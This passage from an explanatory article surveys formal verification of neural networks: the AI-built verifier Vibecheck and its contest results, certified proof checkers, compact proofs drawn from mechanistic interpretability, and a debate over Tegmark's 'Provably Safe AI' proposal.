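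These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. When the researchers ran specifications written by human experts through the first part of the test, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164, so a specification can fail because the model writing the proofs isn't good enough. Newer models would probably also score higher. But even a perfect score would only cover problems that come with a clear description and a working solution to copy from, and recognising stop signs comes with neither.

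### The story of Vibecheck

Vibecheck shows how much AI can help build verifiers for neural networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months by directing Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues list its methods, which include bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes like those in α-CROWN, and a GPU-based form of branch and bound that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

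In its first contest, Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN (21 fewer counterexamples and 35 fewer proofs), which builds on a series of papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck settled more than twice as many queries as nnenum, an older verifier that Wehbe and Bak also worked on, though nnenum ran without a GPU and entered about half as many benchmarks.

AI has therefore made it much quicker to build a competitive verifier, which helps with computation. Vibecheck mostly combines published methods and settled slightly fewer queries than the best existing verifier, so its success doesn't show that AI has overcome exponential growth. Faster development should let researchers try more ideas, some of which may lead to better algorithms.

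It also raises the question of whether to trust a verifier when AI wrote most of its code. Vibecheck lost no points for wrong answers, but a separate proof checker would provide stronger evidence than a contest result. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. With a checker like this, it wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, as long as the verifier produced proofs in the right form.

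### Proofs that use a network's internals

Most verifiers treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers understood how a network computes its answers, they might be able to write much shorter proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

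There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and one way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all of them. A proof can instead use the fairly simple way these transformers work, which is to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. The proof can check from the weights that larger numbers attract more attention, and that attending to a number makes it the model's top answer. Much of this work involves comparing pairs of numbers, and there are only 4,096 pairs.

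Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits on its accuracy. The main difficulty was that explanations leave out many small effects in the weights. If 100 such effects can each change a score by up to 0.01, they may nearly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't account for their pattern has to allow for a total change of 1.

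In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to another mathematical task. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The networks were still tiny and had exact specifications, so the method addresses only the computational part of the problem. To apply it to a large language model, researchers would first need a far more complete explanation of how the model works than anyone has.

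In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark goes further and proposes not deploying the most powerful networks at all. People would instead use them to discover algorithms and knowledge, then have AI turn these into ordinary software with a proof of correctness. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. If so, verifiers could avoid much of the computation that large networks require. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but doubts that it could compete with generally capable AI. Verifying software that reads road signs would also still require a definition of a stop sign.
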